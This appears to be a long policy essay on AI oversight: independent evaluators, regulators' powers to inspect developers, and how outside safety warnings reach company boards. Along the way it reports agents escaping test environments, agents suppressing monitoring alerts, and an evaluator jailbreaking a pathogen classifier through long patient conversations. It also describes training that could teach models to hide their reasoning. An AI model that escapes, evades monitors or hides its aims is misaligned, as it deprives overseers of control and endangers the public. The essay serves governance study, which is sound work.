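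Evaluators who publish their test questions risk having them end up in a model's training data, which would make the model's next score mean little. But if they keep the questions secret, readers can't tell whether the test was any good.

An inspecting body could see the test questions without making them public. Congress created one for company auditors in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. This body is a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. An equivalent for AI could pick one evaluation in five at random, read the contract and raw transcripts, compare the draft report with the published one, and repeat some of the tests. This would be more useful than checking scores alone, because the drafts would show softened wording and abandoned lines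 of inquiry.

The inspectors would need a legal right to confidential material. Under OpenAI's confidentiality terms, an evaluator that gave an inspector transcripts from an unreleased model might breach its contract. Developers would also have to keep old versions of their models, or nobody could repeat the tests.

### Too few qualified people

Nearly all these remedies need more experts, and there are few of them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Fortune (2026) says most of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models, and argues that the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on independent verification, would create a market for it outside them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that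 evaluators need "a viable business model".

Strict independence rules would shrink the supply of qualified evaluators further. Suppose 40 people can judge whether a developer's system for monitoring its agents works. If 15 of them used to work for the developer, ten more own shares in it or a rival, and five others have a partner or close friend on its staff, only ten are left, and some of those will be busy. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

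It makes sense to be stricter about ties that can be ended, such as shareholdings and sales partnerships, than about past employment. An evaluator who spent five years at OpenAI can't undo that, and the experience may be why they know where to look. METR says its recent conflict of interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". For former employees, a waiting period and public disclosure seem better than a ban. The Gujarat results support some tolerance here, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

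In the Gujarat trial, engineering colleges checked the auditors' work. The colleges were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. Government institutes could check AI evaluators' work in the same way, because they have expert staff and don't sell evaluations. But UK AISI and CAISI also test by agreement with developers, so a developer could refuse a repeat check as easily as the original test.

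## What can regulators demand to see inside an AI company?

AI developers can refuse access to external evaluators, and usually to government institutes too. Banks must give their supervisors access, so banking is a useful standard for judging what AI regulators can see.

### What a bank has to show its supervisor

US law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. In practice, they read the bank's internal risk assessments, board papers and minutes, and internal audit reports. They also interview risk staff, so they can compare what the board heard with what those staff think. Each of the largest banks has examiners who work on it all year, often from offices in its building.

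An examiner with these powers could compare the board minutes and the risk file at the AI developer whose vice president waived a required test. The minutes would show that the model was released on schedule, but the test report would be missing from the file. Neither document would explain why, so the examiner would ask the analyst who keeps the file what happened.

Banks would be less open with supervisors if customers and rivals could read the examination results. In the US, examination reports, ratings and the letters that go with them are "confidential supervisory information", which the bank can't publish without the agency's permission. Congress also lets a bank show its supervisor a privileged legal memo without losing the privilege against anyone else. In the UK, an official who leaks a firm's confidential information can be prosecuted. Because of this secrecy, the public can rarely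 tell whether a supervisor is doing its job until a bank fails.

UK financial regulators can also commission a "skilled person" review, a report by an outside expert, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator can use this power when it doubts a bank's controls but lacks the staff to examine them. The regulator either appoints the expert or approves the bank's choice, so the bank, like the companies in the Gujarat trial, can't freely choose its reviewer. The bank pays for the review, and its other contractors have to help the expert. An AI regulator with this power could send in a specialist such as Apollo Research without waiting for the developer to invite it.

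### The EU's powers over documents, models and people

In May 2026, the European Commission still depended on developers' goodwill. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2. OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

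Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep about their models, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the most capable models, this should include internal risk assessments, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

Article 91 doesn't mention board papers. The Commission could probably still ask for some, because companies that sign the Code of Practice have to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, and minutes could show whether the responsible directors ever discussed a model. A request for every board paper from the past year would be harder to justify.

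The AI Act's articles on information and evaluation give no explicit power to interview staff. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer, which under Article 92 can cover internal testing and safeguards. But the article doesn't let officials choose whom they talk to, and the company's lawyers may answer a written request on its behalf. EU competition inspectors, by contrast, can ask any employee at a company under inspection to explain a document. Employees of AI developers can contact the AI Office through a confidential whistleblower tool, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but this depends on someone deciding to come forward.

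The EU's power over models is much stronger. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which has applied since August, the Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". On paper, that is more than METR has at Anthropic under an agreement that excludes model architecture.

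The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and the developer can object to its choice. In judging the experts' independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have recent agreements with developers. These don't automatically disqualify either organization, but the Commission would have to weigh them before appointing one.

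Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

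The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious harm. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. These measures are most useful against developers that want European customers, and would do less about a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research in San Francisco.

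### Reports to the AI Office, and its first requests

The Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office some information without being asked. Besides the risk report due before a model's release, they must submit their safety framework and report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they must file the first incident report within five days of learning that the model was involved.

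The Code also asks for independent external evaluation, with two main exceptions. Developers can skip the evaluation if they can show that the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

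Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. The Act requires evaluation, but the specific terms on outside evaluators come from the voluntary Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could try to show that it meets the Act some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

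The AI Office sent its first binding requests at the end of August. One set, sent to developers, covered security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that a Commission spokesman didn't name the recipients.

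On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also says the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

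A regulator can fine a company for hiding a record, but better legal powers alone can't produce a record that nobody made. Asking for the record may still help, because a company that has to count its incidents may discover that its monitoring can't count them.

The AI Office may also struggle to use the powers it has. etailment reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models itself. Until these are ready, it may have to test on a developer's own systems or rely on outside experts.

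### What the US states receive

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to disclose information. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report before each release on their risk assessments and the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The state has no express right to the full assessments, so it depends on the company's judgment about what to leave out.

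SB 53 does not mention board papers or official interviews with risk staff, but it protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a danger to the state attorney general. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to update their officers and directors on them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

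Under the law, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody, the developer may not have to report it, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The department already has staff who know how to examine companies, because it supervises banks and insurers, but under this act the office will rely mainly on what developers file. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

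Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor can read files that a regulator never receives, and could find the waived test in the developer's release records. How much this helps the state depends on what the auditor must report, because a regulator who gets only a short opinion can't check whether the auditor asked the right people.

Two other California measures, introduced in 2025, also rely on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection could encourage developers to seek certification, but it could also shield a careless developer certified by a lenient body. AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct, and limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited. Neither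 measure is designed to let state officials read developers' internal files themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a national system of outside review. It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with other cosponsors.

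The government would license the organizations that do the reviews and could revoke a license for poor work. This would give reviewers a reason to be accurate, as the repeat checks did in Gujarat. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants it to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without them, the government could learn of a serious problem from an audit months before it had the power to act.

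Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The public would gain only if the federal regulator is stricter than the states it replaces. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package of AI bills could get a floor vote in December. OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement.

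The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is the voluntary alternative. It has four layers: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees everything.

Under the accord's terms, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Each company also designates an independent committee of its board to oversee the teams operating the controls. The committee receives reports from those teams and from internal and external auditors and evaluators, and must ensure that any problems they identify are fixed.

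The board clause is better than much of what the AI laws require, because the outsider's report should reach directors who can order fixes. The auditor clause is weaker, because an auditor could correctly report that a classifier operates as intended even if the developer designed it to block only simple requests for pathogen instructions. The quoted terms also give the auditor no right to see particular documents or publish anything, and they don't require the report to be sent to a government.

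The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the ones auditors use to judge them. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

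*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect less from a voluntary arrangement. The researchers studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in sectors such as nuclear power and health care. They judged that self-regulation, even with government help, would achieve low security and low compliance among AI developers, while legally enforced standards would do well on both but burden companies most. Their ratings rest on case studies and interviews, and concern protection against theft and tampering rather than whether a model is dangerous. Still, they found that compliance suffers if a system lacks capable institutions, clear requirements, checks or enforcement, and the accord has no enforcement and hardly any detailed requirements.

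The table compares a bank supervisor's access with access under the EU, California and accord terms. "Silent" means the text doesn't mention the power, though another law may grant it.

| | Internal risk assessments | Board papers | Interviews with risk staff | Action on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can order changes and impose penalties |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request | Silent; perhaps available if needed to assess compliance | Silent; voluntary dialogue only | Fines, required safeguards, removal from the EU market |
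| California SB 53 | Published reports, and summaries for internal use | Silent | Silent; staff may report dangers themselves | Attorney general can sue for penalties |
| White House accord | Silent on government access | Silent on government access | Silent on government access | None for the government; the board committee must see that problems are fixed |

### When the authority arrives after the damage

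Authorities with general powers can fill some of the gaps in this table once they suspect wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and take testimony under oath. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

The FTC could obtain board minutes or question a risk analyst. But its main consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so its lawyers will look for false claims or harm to consumers. If a developer described its weak tests honestly, the FTC might have little to prosecute as deception.

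California used its general powers against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. It mentions no separate claim under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that break other laws.

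According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

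The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, they would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. A court could find far more violations, for example by counting each misled customer separately. But the larger threats are probably an order to change how OpenAI tests its models and an order to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

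A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal emails and make its executives testify, which none of the AI-specific texts in the table clearly does. But a lawsuit takes years and usually starts after something has gone wrong. In the example of the model three weeks from release, the vice president's waiver might come out in court long after the model had been replaced.

### Trade secrets, lawyers and shorter memos

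Developers' most obvious objection to inspection is that regulators could leak their secrets. Publication is a larger risk, and most of the laws treat the two separately. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The EU regulation protects business secrets in formal proceedings. If a case file contains another company's secrets, the accused developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see them, but the developer itself can't.

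Regulators can also be hacked. In April 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had got into its officials' email, which held sensitive information about banks' finances. Theft of model weights could be worse, since the thief would have a working model. The EU regulation makes such theft harder to prevent in one respect, because the Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to keep the evaluation confidential, and those logs could reveal a theft. It would be safer for someone independent of both the Commission and the developer to hold the logs.

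Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, is a better reason to withhold some documents. A developer should be able to ask its lawyer whether a release breaks the law without having to disclose the answer to the attorney general. But it might also start sending every awkward risk assessment through its legal department to keep it from regulators. Courts don't always accept this. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even if it hadn't commissioned this one through lawyers.

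Banks can show privileged documents to a regulator without losing the privilege, but AI developers generally lack this protection. If a developer volunteers a legal memo to a state attorney general, people suing the developer may argue that it has given up the privilege. Extending the banking rule to AI would let regulators see more, with little harm to anyone else.

The most serious objection is that staff will write less down. A researcher who thinks a safeguard is failing may say so in conversation rather than in a memo that could appear in a lawsuit. California's case gives them reason to worry, because Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. These include its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also quotes OpenAI's count of 80 incidents, which a company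 that kept no count could not have supplied.

This is a reason to keep routine supervision separate from lawsuits, as banking partly does, and to count prompt reporting in a company's favor, but it isn't a good reason to keep regulators out. Even if employees avoid writing frank memos, agents' logs and test results still exist, and the law can require developers to keep them. It can also require a short record of who approved each release and which tests they waived. Even if a cautious executive wrote only one line in that record, an official with the power to interview staff would know whom to ask about it.

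## How do outside findings reach the board?

An accurate warning has no effect if the people who can stop a release never read it, or read a weaker version. An outsider's finding usually passes through several employees before it reaches a director, and each can have honest reasons to edit it.

### One warning, from test log to boardroom

Three weeks before the developer's model is due for release, the external evaluator tries to get pathogen instructions past the classifier in 40 long, patient conversations. According to the test log, 12 of them worked. The evaluator warns in its draft report that the safeguard fails against this kind of attack.

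The evaluator's draft report goes to the contact team, the employees who arrange access and answer questions. They should check it for mistakes, since the evaluator may, for example, have attacked an old version of the classifier. But they can also ask for gentler wording, such as "performs less well" instead of "fails", or hold the draft for a week while engineers try to reproduce the attack. If the company already knows about the attack, the team may not pass the warning on.

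The safety lead combines the warning with the company's own results. If staff ran 960 simpler attacks and the classifier stopped them all, the safety lead can truthfully write in the summary that 12 of 1,000 attacks, or 1.2%, got through, although the dangerous kind worked 30% of the time. The safety lead might wait for more tests before telling anyone senior. Or engineers might retrain the classifier, and the safety lead might then consider the problem solved and leave out the warning, even though nobody has tried a variation of the attack on the new version.

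The executive who decides on the release may therefore see only one line about a low failure rate, and often also decides what the board hears and when. If the model launches on a Tuesday and the board committee meets the following Thursday, the directors will learn about the weakness after customers have the model.

The committee can also lose the warning. Its members may have two hours for a dozen topics, and they can postpone the item to the next meeting or note it without asking anyone to report back. Even if nobody has lied along the way, the version that reaches them may state only that outside testers found a limited weakness in one safeguard and that the team has addressed it.

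### How auditors and bank supervisors get through

Companies' financial auditors once had a similar problem, because they dealt mainly with the managers whose accounts they were checking. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the auditor of a company listed in the US has reported directly to the audit committee, the independent directors who hire the auditor and set its fee. The auditor must tell the committee in writing about serious weaknesses in financial controls. It must also report disagreements with management and any serious difficulty in getting information. For example, if a finance manager stalls for a month before handing over a file, the committee should hear about it.

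Under an older rule, an auditor who finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts must report it to the full board if management doesn't correct it. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If the auditor gets no proof that the board did so, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day.

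Bank supervisors also write to the board. When examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency find a serious weakness, they issue a notice called a "matter requiring attention". In it they explain the problem, its cause, what could happen if the bank does nothing, and what the bank must do. Management commits to a plan with dates and responsible people, and the board has to make sure management carries it out. The examiners keep the matter open until they have checked that the fix works and is likely to last.

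Such a process would have made the classifier warning much harder to lose. With a named recipient on the board, the contact team couldn't keep the draft to itself. A deadline would stop the company from holding it until after the launch. Management would have to state in writing whether it was fixing the problem, accepting the risk or disputing the finding, and someone would have to sign that answer. A follow-up check by someone other than the engineers who made the repair would then show whether the new classifier resists variations of the attack.

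Companies often neglect to follow up on known problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

Even a complete process needs enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its directors knew about the problems, but supervisors did too little to make the bank fix them quickly.

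### What Anthropic's policy says

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026), staff draft a risk report every three to six months. The report, along with internal feedback and any available external feedback, goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

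They wait until then to send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The policy doesn't list outsiders' feedback among these documents. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' AI.

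Risk reports don't accompany every model release, so months might pass before the classifier warning appears in one. The trust also gets regular briefings on tests and safeguards, so it could hear about the warning sooner.

The policy requires an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". A model that was good at helping people make pathogens but poor at research wouldn't qualify. Anthropic says it is working toward regular external review anyway.

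In a formal review, the reviewer receives the risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The directors may therefore have the report for 37 days before they get an outside opinion on it and on the decisions management has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

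The reviewer's written report covers its disagreements with Anthropic and its recommendations for reducing risk. The policy says the reviewer will publish the report, but doesn't say that anyone will deliver it to the board, and sets no deadline for the company to answer the recommendations. Individual contracts may give the reviewer a direct route to the board, but the policy discloses none.

Directors can read a published review like anyone else, but the public version may leave out the most useful parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the information could help other developers move faster. That concern doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so the board could receive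 the full version.

Anthropic's own employees have a better-defined route to the board than outside evaluators do. If an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, such as a colleague skipping a required test, the company must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document what it found. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. This route is only for breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover a classifier that fails even though everyone followed the rules.

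| Who reports | Who receives it | Deadline | Written answer | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US listed company | Audit committee | Before the auditor issues its opinion; much shorter for serious illegal acts | The board must notify the SEC of serious illegal acts that management leaves uncorrected | The next audit |
| US national bank examiner | Board and management | Dates in the bank's plan | Yes, a plan to correct the problem | Examiners test the fix before closing the matter |
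| External reviewer under Anthropic's policy | The public; the board isn't named | 30 days for the reviewer, none stated for Anthropic's answer | None required | None required |
| Anthropic employee reporting a breach | Chosen executives, then the board through quarterly updates | "Promptly" | Anthropic must document its findings | Anthropic must correct confirmed problems |

Reviewers sometimes do their own follow-up. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version and promised another review if the revisions materially affected its opinion.

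According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed its registration papers with the SEC. If it lists its shares, US rules will give its financial auditor a direct line to an audit committee, but they won't give one to outsiders who test its models.

### The trust's unused power

Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five trustees whose position should insulate them from financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, so the board has reason to listen to them.

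On April 29, 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust two further powers. The trust can request an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers Anthropic picks need the trust's approval. Under the July policy, the trust can limit its request to one section, and the review can be private. A trustee worried about the pathogen classifier could therefore press for a review of just the section that covers it.

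The August 2026 risk report seems a good occasion to use the power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons hadn't run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models. The February report had missed this gap, so a director who relied on it would have had too favorable a picture.

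The Next Web says the trust had not asked for a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the same and adds that if he were a trustee, he would at least request a review next time.

Outsiders, including SecureBio, have been reviewing parts of the report anyway, though CNA doesn't say who asked for SecureBio's review. The trust may have thought these reviews were enough. But if the trust requested its own review, it could raise a question that management would rather avoid, and the trustees would be waiting for the answer.

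### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, the advisory group reviews evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision. The advisory group can ask independent experts for an opinion, which it considers with the other evidence.

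The board committee can review these decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. As these documents describe it, an outsider's warning goes first to the advisory group or its support staff, then to an executive, and then to the committee in a briefing. An agreement with a particular evaluator could add a more direct route.

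When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model met the company's own release thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business. The chair may attend the business board's meetings, however, and so doesn't have to rely only on prepared briefings. But the attorney general was describing what the committee may do, and the committee has to learn of a weakness before it can stop a release over it.

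Findings about Google DeepMind's models must pass through more layers to reach the board, because the laboratory is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a warning threshold triggers a response plan, which internal councils review. One is the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. These councils have technical knowledge that most corporate directors lack, but their members work for the company, so a warning they receive would still need to be passed on to the board.

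Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, lets the company bring in outside experts when it assesses risks, and leaves decisions about models to senior company leaders. Outside findings about privacy already have a direct route to Meta's board. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent assessor to check the company's privacy program and report every quarter to a board committee. The assessor can't rely mainly on what management says. This arrangement shows that a large technology company can operate with such an assessor, but not that developers would volunteer for one, because Meta accepted it as part of a settlement that also cost the company $5 billion.

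All these documents predate the White House accord of September 2026, in which the companies promised that a board committee would receive outside evaluators' reports. If they keep that promise, the reports should reach the directors, though perhaps still through management.

### Internal audit as the collecting point

Internal audit already reports to the board and has a method for following up on problems. In a sample finding from the paper by Gomez and colleagues, the company deletes incident logs before investigators can use them. The finding includes a risk rating, a recommendation to keep the logs of flagged sessions for perhaps 90 days, a response from management, an owner and a due date. Auditors need evidence that the problem has been fixed before they close the finding.

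Adding outsiders' findings to the same register would be a small step. The evaluator would send its report to the head of internal audit and the contact team at the same time. Internal audit would leave the wording alone, get management to name an owner and a date, and later compare the board's summary with the original. An auditor making that comparison would notice that a 30% failure rate had become 1.2%.

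Gomez and colleagues don't go this far. They propose that internal auditors work with outside specialists on some audits, but say future research should clarify how internal audit, external evaluations, safety teams and the board fit together. Their arguments still partly support the idea, because internal auditors know the company, can track a repair over time, and can read sensitive material without taking it outside the company's security systems.

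Speed is a problem, because even the "rapid assurance" reviews that Gomez and colleagues suggest for unexpected problems take six to eight weeks. If internal audit insisted on such a review before passing on the classifier warning, the model would have been out for at least three weeks when the review finished. Internal audit would have to forward the warning first and check the repair afterward.

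Internal audit would also be one more department that a warning has to pass through. Its staff may not understand the attack, and its head still has to work with the executives every day. The paper warns that shared audits can leave it unclear who is responsible for a finding and for fixing it. This would be worse if internal audit had hired the evaluator, since the evaluator might assume that internal audit was getting the problem fixed while internal audit waited for a retest. Some developers may not have an internal audit department that covers safety.

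### Straight to the board, or through management?

Problems usually get fixed faster when outsiders report them to management rather than the board. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained an access key and were using models without permission, including its powerful Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A board probably couldn't have met that quickly. But reporting to the board can be faster when the problem is a decision, such as an executive's refusal to delay a launch.

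Managers may also know things that the evaluator doesn't. For example, the monitoring system might ban most accounts long before the patient attack succeeded. A director who read only the warning might stop a release for no good reason. But the people with this context often want the model released, and some of their pay may depend on it, so the board should get the warning along with the context.

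The best argument for sending outside findings through management is that many directors couldn't understand a raw technical report. For example, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined its trust, and the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Bernanke has run an institution that supervises banks, and Narasimhan has taken dozens of medicines through development and approval, so both should recognize a serious outside finding. But neither is an obvious choice to judge whether 40 conversations were a fair test of a classifier.

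METR says that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. A summary that hides this uncertainty would be easier for directors to read but would give them false confidence.

Audit committees offer a partial model for dealing with directors' lack of technical expertise. US listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. Companies could make the same disclosure about AI expertise on a safety committee, and that committee could question the evaluator without managers present. Even directors who couldn't reproduce an attack can ask how often it worked, what a successful attacker would gain, and who has tested the fix.

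Only serious findings should go to the board. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in one project, and engineers could deal with most problems of that kind. If directors received every report, they might miss a serious one. The developer and the evaluator could agree beforehand on what counts as serious, for instance the failure of a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, or an attempt by staff to suppress a finding. The evaluator should decide whether a finding meets that standard, because otherwise the contact team could classify it as minor.

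The evaluator can report those serious findings to management and the board committee on the same day. The classifier warning might be ready 17 days before the planned release. Management could have five days to answer in writing, and the evaluator could then have a week to test the repair. The committee would then have five days to meet, review the warning, the answer and the new test results, and decide whether to delay the release.

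## What happens when a developer and an evaluator disagree?

The evaluator that got past the pathogen classifier in 12 of 40 conversations could disagree with the developer about the facts, what they prove, or how much risk is acceptable.

A dispute over facts is usually the easiest to settle. If engineers say the evaluator attacked last week's classifier and the current one stops all 40 attacks, someone can check the version number and rerun the attacks.

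The two may also agree that 12 attempts succeeded but disagree about what that shows. The developer says its monitoring would have banned a real user long before the attack worked. The evaluator replies that nobody has tested the monitoring against someone who keeps opening new accounts. More tests would help, but the release is three weeks away, so someone has to judge the existing evidence.

A developer and an evaluator may agree that a release has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack but disagree about whether to take that chance. No test can settle that disagreement. The developer may think the model's benefits justify the risk, while the evaluator thinks a company has no right to impose it on strangers.

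Even facts can be hard to settle when only the developer has them. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its aims. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but interviewed only one before finishing the review.

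### The survey of 16 employees

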